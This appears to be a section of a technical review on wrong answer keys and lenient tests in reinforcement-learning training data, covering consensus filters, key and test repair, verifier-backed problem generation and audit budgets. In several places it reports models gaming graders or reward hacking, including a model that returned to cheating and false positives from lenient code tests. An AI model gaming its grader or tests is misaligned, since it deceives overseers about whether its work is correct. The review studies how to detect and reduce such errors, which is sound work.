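1. The model Mistral Large 2 attempted each problem 16 times. Mistral removed the problems it never solved or nearly always solved, and used the rest to train a 24-billion-parameter model by reinforcement learning.
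2. This stronger model attempted the entire original set, again 16 times per problem. Mistral removed the easiest problems and those still unsolved. It also removed problems where most samples gave the same answer and that answer contradicted the key.

The filter reduced 501,000 problems to 38,000. Mistral added the second stage because Mistral Large 2 alone would have discarded many difficult but sound problems. If each stage covered all 501,000 problems, the filter required about 16 million attempts. The published totals do not separate problems removed because the model's answers contradicted the answer key from those removed for being too easy or too hard, so they cannot be used to estimate how many keys were wrong.

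Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, compare a weak model with a strong one. They built a training set covering six subjects, from mathematics to reading tables, and had Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and the stronger Qwen3-30B attempt each task 16 times. They dropped a task in any of these cases:

- The weak model solved it at least 15 times.
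- The strong model never solved it, which they treat as a sign of an ambiguous task or a wrong label.
- The weak model solved it more often than the strong one. They attribute this mostly to wrong keys that the weak model had memorised from earlier training data.

The third rule can remove problems with faulty keys that a filter based on one model's pass rate would keep. In the integral example, a model matches the faulty key in two of eight attempts, so the problem appears to be at the edge of its ability. If a stronger model almost always gives the true answer, it will almost never match the key, so the rule will remove the problem.

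Chance can also trigger this rule. If both models have a true pass rate of 50% on a sound task, the weak one will score higher about 43% of the time when each makes 16 attempts. This mistake is rarer when the strong model is much better, but then the strong model is also likely to solve the task nearly every time, which leaves less for a capable model to learn.

#### Ranking tasks by how much a model can learn

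In mathematics and science, Cheng and colleagues also measured learnability by the difference between the two pass rates. A large difference means a better model can solve the task, so the weak model could gain from practising it. In science, where the grader was a small language model, they kept only tasks with a difference of at least 0.5. This and the other rules cut the number of science tasks from 31,700 to 3,600.

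The idea goes back to a method for supervised learning called RHO-LOSS, published in 2022. It gives each training example a score:

score = loss of the current model − loss of a reference model trained on separate data

The loss measures how badly a model predicts the example's label. A mislabelled example has a high loss for both models, so its score is low and training tends to skip it. The reward variance p(1 − p) uses only the current model, so it cannot distinguish a task that the model is starting to learn from one with an unreliable label.

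In reinforcement learning, a learnability score compares rewards, not correctness. If the reference model has learned to game the grader, the score will favour tasks where gaming works. In the integral example, a reference model that guesses the faulty key 90% of the time would make the problem look highly learnable for a model that matches the key 25% of the time. This could also happen when a developer trains the reference model on the data that model will later filter, as Mistral did, because the reference model may already have learned some of the wrong keys.

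#### How a consensus filter deletes hard problems

Mistral's rule about contradicted keys depends on the majority answer among samples being right. It usually is on easy problems, but on hard ones many samples may make the same mistake, and the rule then deletes a problem with a correct key.

Suppose 5% of answer keys are wrong at every level of difficulty. On easy problems, a majority of samples agree on the right answer 90% of the time and on a wrong answer 2% of the time. On hard problems, these figures are 30% and 20%. In the remaining cases, no answer has a majority. Assume a wrong majority never matches a wrong key.

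| Problems | Share deleted | Share of deleted problems with correct keys |
|---|---|---|
| Easy, 5% of keys wrong | 6.5% | 29% |
| Hard, 5% of keys wrong | 21.5% | 88% |
| Hard, 20% of keys wrong | 26% | 62% |

Most of the hard problems that the rule deletes therefore have correct keys, even when wrong keys are four times as common among them. Those correct keys would teach the model to avoid mistakes it usually makes. The rule also keeps a problem if most samples share the key's mistake, although predictable wrong keys are the kind that can reward gaming.

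A consensus filter may still be worthwhile when problems are plentiful. But it removes grading errors at the edge of the model's ability partly by discarding the problems there, so a low error rate in the remaining data does not show that the grader is reliable on hard problems.

### Repairing keys and tests

Repairing a task keeps it in the training set. Another option is to leave the errors in place and correct for them in the training algorithm, which has worked when the errors are random but much less well when they come from particular questions.

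#### Wrong answer keys

Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, re-examined earlier claims that models learn almost as well from wrong answer keys as from right ones. Those claims relied on a set of mathematics problems whose keys were wrong answers by Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Zhu and Kang checked the set with two versions of GPT-5 and a symbolic checker, and removed the 16.4% of problems whose supposedly wrong keys could be right. Training on the remaining 12,769 problems caused the 9.8-point loss of accuracy mentioned earlier, and was no better than rewarding the model just for putting its answer in a box.

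Zhu and Kang then made half of the answer keys wrong and tried five alternatives to ordinary GRPO. Two used dynamic sampling, and one corrected rewards for known error rates. All five left the model 3.1–7.3% less accurate than GRPO with correct keys, and none was consistently better than GRPO with the same wrong keys. The correction failed even though it used the true error rates.

It failed because an average error rate does not describe any single question. Suppose half the keys are wrong and the grader's average false-negative and false-positive rates are 50% and 10%. The formula by Cai and colleagues, described earlier, turns a pass into a reward of 2.25 and a fail into −0.25. On a question with a correct key, this widens a reward gap that already favoured right answers. On the integral with the faulty key, the two wrong answers receive 2.25 each and the six right answers −0.25 each.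 The update still favours the wrong answer, because a correction that treats all questions alike never ranks a fail above a pass.

The same argument applies to other corrections based on average rates. They rely on errors cancelling out over many attempts, as random errors do. A wrong answer key rewards the same wrong answer every time, so more attempts only reinforce it. To reverse the comparison, a developer has to know which keys are wrong, and finding them is most of the work of repairing them.

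Zhu and Kang tested repair on a different kind of task, in which a model translates questions into database queries. One author corrected 372 (62%) of the 600 items in a sample from a dataset called BIRD, and a second checked the corrections. All five models tested, with 32 to 685 billion parameters, were 5.7–12.1% more accurate after training on the corrected items than on the originals. An algorithmic correction did not consistently help here either. Gupta and Joshi conclude that re-checking labels was the only remedy that worked for wrong answer keys. The evidence for repair comes only from the BIRD sample.

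An answer checker's wrong rejection is easier to fix than a wrong answer key, because a second check against the correct key can catch it. Gupta and Joshi describe TinyV, which rechecks answers with a small language model only when the rule-based checker rejects them. It raised accuracy by 2.6–2.8 points and added 6% to the time per training step. The small model may wrongly accept some answers, and its false-positive rate is unreported.

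#### Lenient tests

In the Python test suites that Zhang measured, the worst 18 of the 250 training tasks (7%) accounted for about half of all false positives in the rewards. Fixing those tasks could therefore remove about half of the false positives. This estimate is based on the error counts, not on a repair experiment, and some of the 18 tasks ranked so high because the extra tests were wrong, not the original ones.

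An audit like Zhang's, which samples programs from the untrained model, is easy to run if a larger test suite already exists. But it gives little information about hard tasks, because few programs pass them, and these are the tasks where grading should be least reliable if the clustering argument is right. In three tasks that appeared to have no leak, more than half of the rewards later went to false positives. The untrained models had passed two of these tasks once each in 16 attempts, and the third four times. At a pass rate of 5%, collecting ten passing programs would take about 200 attempts.

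Programs written during training can fill some of this gap without extra sampling. Zhang ran these programs through the extra tests and found leaks in 74 tasks that the first audit had scored as clean.

New tests can also grade incorrectly. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, used a language model to strengthen 11 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. A second model judged the repairs and approved those to 10 of the tasks. But when Rajan ran the generated tests against the correct reference fix, 65 of the 105 tests with a clear result rejected it. Adding a test that rejects a correct fix would replace a false positive with a false negative, and might make the task impossible.

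Discarding those tests left only 3 of the 11 tasks repaired. Letting the model retry raised this to 9, at a cost Gupta and Joshi put at $3.60. But the judge model only predicted that the new tests would catch the wrong solutions, and a test that accepts the reference fix may still reject other correct fixes, which is the most common fault in SWE-Gym.

It is less clear that repairing lenient tests makes a better model. Zhang's much stricter tests barely improved accuracy on new tasks. Zhang and colleagues found something similar with the hardened SWE-Gym set, where 493 new tests on 143 tasks caught about a quarter of the false positives. Models trained on the hardened and audited sets scored almost the same on SWE-bench Verified, and the 1.1-point difference on SWE-bench Pro was well within the variation between runs.

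The models also barely adapted to the new tests. On the hardened tasks, training reward was 13 points lower than with the original tests. Applying the new tests to programs from models that had never trained on them lowered the reward by nearly as much. Training with the new tests raised the pass rate on them by only 0.4 points in one comparison and 1.8 in another. This suggests that most of these false positives were ordinary mistakes rather than tricks the models had learned to repeat.

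The benchmarks could also have missed an improvement, because they too produce some false positives. Zhang and colleagues cite a larger project, Arctic-SWE, that did report a gain from strengthening the tests of 4,889 tasks, although from single training runs. False positives that a model can trigger deliberately matter most to the clustering argument, and neither experiment contained many of them.

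### Generating hard tasks with checkable answers

A developer who needs hard tasks can also generate them in a form that a program can check. Lai, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Verifier-Backed Hard Problem Generation for Mathematical Reasoning*, modify the self-play approach of *R-Zero*, which takes its answer keys from majority votes. In the new method, called VHG, the model that writes a problem must also supply a solution, an independent checker decides whether the pair is valid, and a second model attempts the problem. The writer's reward is

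reward = V × (1 − a)

where V is 1 if the checker accepts the pair and 0 otherwise, and a is the share of attempts in which the second model solves the problem. An invalid problem earns nothing, however often the second model fails it.

Integration suits this method because differentiating a proposed answer is much easier than finding one. The writer proposes a function to integrate and its antiderivative, and the algebra program SymPy differentiates the antiderivative to check whether the result matches the function. Over 200 training steps, the share of valid pairs rose from 31% to 76%. The second model's pass rate on valid problems rose from 36% to 42%, then fell to 18% as the problems became harder.

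After three rounds, Qwen3-4B-Base solved the following percentages of new integration problems in a single attempt:

| Training | Competition problems | Qualifier problems | Stress test |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.8 | 52.5 | 43.3 |
| Ordinary GRPO | 38.8 | 66.5 | 60.2 |
| *R-Zero* | 30.5 | 62.0 | 51.0 |
| VHG | 51.0 | 74.6 | 67.8 |

Unlike *R-Zero*, VHG begins by fine-tuning the writer on examples. Ordinary GRPO scored 42.9% on the competition problems when Lai and colleagues added fine-tuning data, so the data probably explains only part of VHG's lead.

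The method also keeps problems that a consensus filter would lose. *R-Zero* can only label a problem with an answer that appears in its samples, so it cannot label the problem correctly when every sample is wrong. Valid problems of this kind made up 4.6% of VHG's candidates in the first round and 8.7% in the third.

For general mathematics, Lai and colleagues replaced SymPy with a language model that judges whether the problem and solution are valid. Average accuracy rose from 56.8% to 69.0%, and VHG beat *R-Zero* on every benchmark except GSM8K, a set of primary-school problems. But this reintroduces judge-model errors, and the reward makes them matter more. If the judge accepts an invalid problem, every attempt to solve it may fail, and the model that wrote it then gets the maximum reward.

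Selecting the hardest accepted problems would also concentrate such errors. Suppose the writer produces 700 valid and 300 invalid problems, and the judge accepts all the valid ones and 5% of the invalid ones. Then 2% of the accepted problems are invalid. If the second model never solves the invalid problems and fails every attempt at 7% of the valid ones, 23% of the accepted problems it never solves are invalid. An exact checker avoids this, but few subjects have one.

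Problems with known solutions are another source of checkable tasks. Chambon, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization*, started with 12,275 programming-contest problems that came with human-written programs. They reran these programs to confirm which were correct. A language model then wrote code to generate new test inputs, and the researchers kept an input only if the human solutions agreed on the output. They also dropped problems that had few correct solutions or many wrong programs that passed the tests. This left 2,723 problems, or 22% of the original set.

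Agreement between separately written programs is better evidence than agreement between samples from one model, because people are less likely to make identical mistakes. The rule still has a drawback for hard problems, since the problems with few correct solutions are probably often the hardest. Chambon and colleagues wanted to train models to write faster programs, so they report large gains in speed but do not isolate the effect of cleaner tests on correctness.

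### Training on easier tasks

If graders err more on hard tasks, a developer could avoid many grading errors by training on easier ones. In the illustrative model from the previous section, easier tasks reduced both the error rate and the gain from each exploitable error. But learning would be slower, and the trained model might be less able to solve hard problems.

Cheng and colleagues measured part of this drawback by training Qwen2.5-7B for 200 steps on either their full set of math problems or a harder, filtered subset.

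| Benchmark | All problems | Harder subset |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 75.8 | 78.6 |
| AMC | 52.1 | 58.4 |
| AIME 2024 | 15.8 | 21.7 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 82.3 | 73.1 |
| LiveCodeBench (harder programming) | 11.1 | 10.7 |
| HiTab (tables) | 56.5 | 53.5 |
| MultiHiertt (harder tables) | 32.0 | 35.5 |

The easier mixture lowered scores by about 3 points on MATH-500 and 6 on the two harder mathematics benchmarks. These differences may overstate the effect of difficulty, because the filter also removed problems with suspected wrong answer keys. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so the gap there is fewer than two problems.

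Training on harder mathematics also damaged some other skills. HumanEval accuracy was 9.2 points lower, mainly because it collapsed after about 100 steps. Hard tasks are therefore not always better for training a general model, even with a perfect grader.

Training on other subjects also helps more on easy tasks than on hard ones. In a separate experiment with 3,000 tasks from each subject, Cheng and colleagues found that it readily improved results on MATH-500 and HumanEval but did much less for the harder AIME 2024 and LiveCodeBench. A developer who wants a model to solve hard problems probably has to train it on some.

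Choosing easier tasks helps when errors come from difficulty, as with a judge that cannot solve the problem, but it does little about a requirement missing from a task description. SWE-Gym's filtered set was easier than the original, with an average starting pass rate of 57% instead of 48%, yet flawed tasks supplied about the same share of the gradient in both. Easier tasks do not always prevent gaming either, since one of the two models in *From Rebound to Remedy* still returned to cheating.

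### Where a limited audit budget should go

Auditing a task does most to clean up the gradient if the task is likely to be flawed and often contributes to training. The expected number of affected groups that an audit finds is

P(task is flawed) × gradient-carrying groups per flawed task

The three training runs on the original SWE-Gym set give these values:

| Tasks | Chance of a flaw | Groups per flawed task | Groups found per task audited |
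|---|---|---|---|
| Never solved | 74% | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Sometimes solved | 20% | 5.4 | 1.1 |

Auditing a sometimes-solved task therefore finds about four times as many affected groups as auditing a never-solved one, even though the never-solved task is almost four times as likely to be flawed. Auditing never-solved tasks is still useful because it recovers hard tasks that the model can learn from once their descriptions are fixed.

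If errors cluster by difficulty, auditors should start with the harder tasks among those the model sometimes solves. To find false positives, they need to read only the attempts that earned a reward. The audit must continue during training, because the edge of the model's ability moves and adaptive schedulers keep adding harder tasks.

If errors cluster by environment instead, pass rates are a poor guide to finding them. Zhang's count of 18 leaky tasks suggests that it is better to check a few tasks from each source and then focus on the worst sources. The choice of problems to check or label can matter more than their number. Gupta and Joshi cite a study of models trained on their own majority votes, in which adding correct labels for 20% of the problems prevented collapse when the researchers chose those problems carefully, but not when they chose them at random.

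If errors are spread evenly or grow with the capability gap, there is no reason to spend most of the budget on one group of tasks. Improving the grader is then a better use of the money, because one improvement applies to every task. The developer also has to retest the grader on each new model's output, because a judge that catches a weak model's mistakes may miss a stronger model's.

A pilot audit can show which of these patterns holds. Detecting a difference between flaw rates of 20% and 40% takes about 80 tasks from each range of pass rates, at the usual 5% significance level and 80% power. At SWE-Gym's price, auditing 160 tasks would cost a little over $200. Careful human checking, like that of the BIRD queries, would cost far more.

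The pilot should include tasks that the model solves often, because lenient tests can make a task look easy. Rajan compared 134 submissions to SWE-bench Verified on tasks that people had rated as equally difficult. The average pass rate was 14 percentage points higher on tasks where Rajan had found a wrong solution that passed the tests. An audit limited to tasks with low pass rates would miss many of these and make grading errors seem more concentrated on hard tasks than they are.
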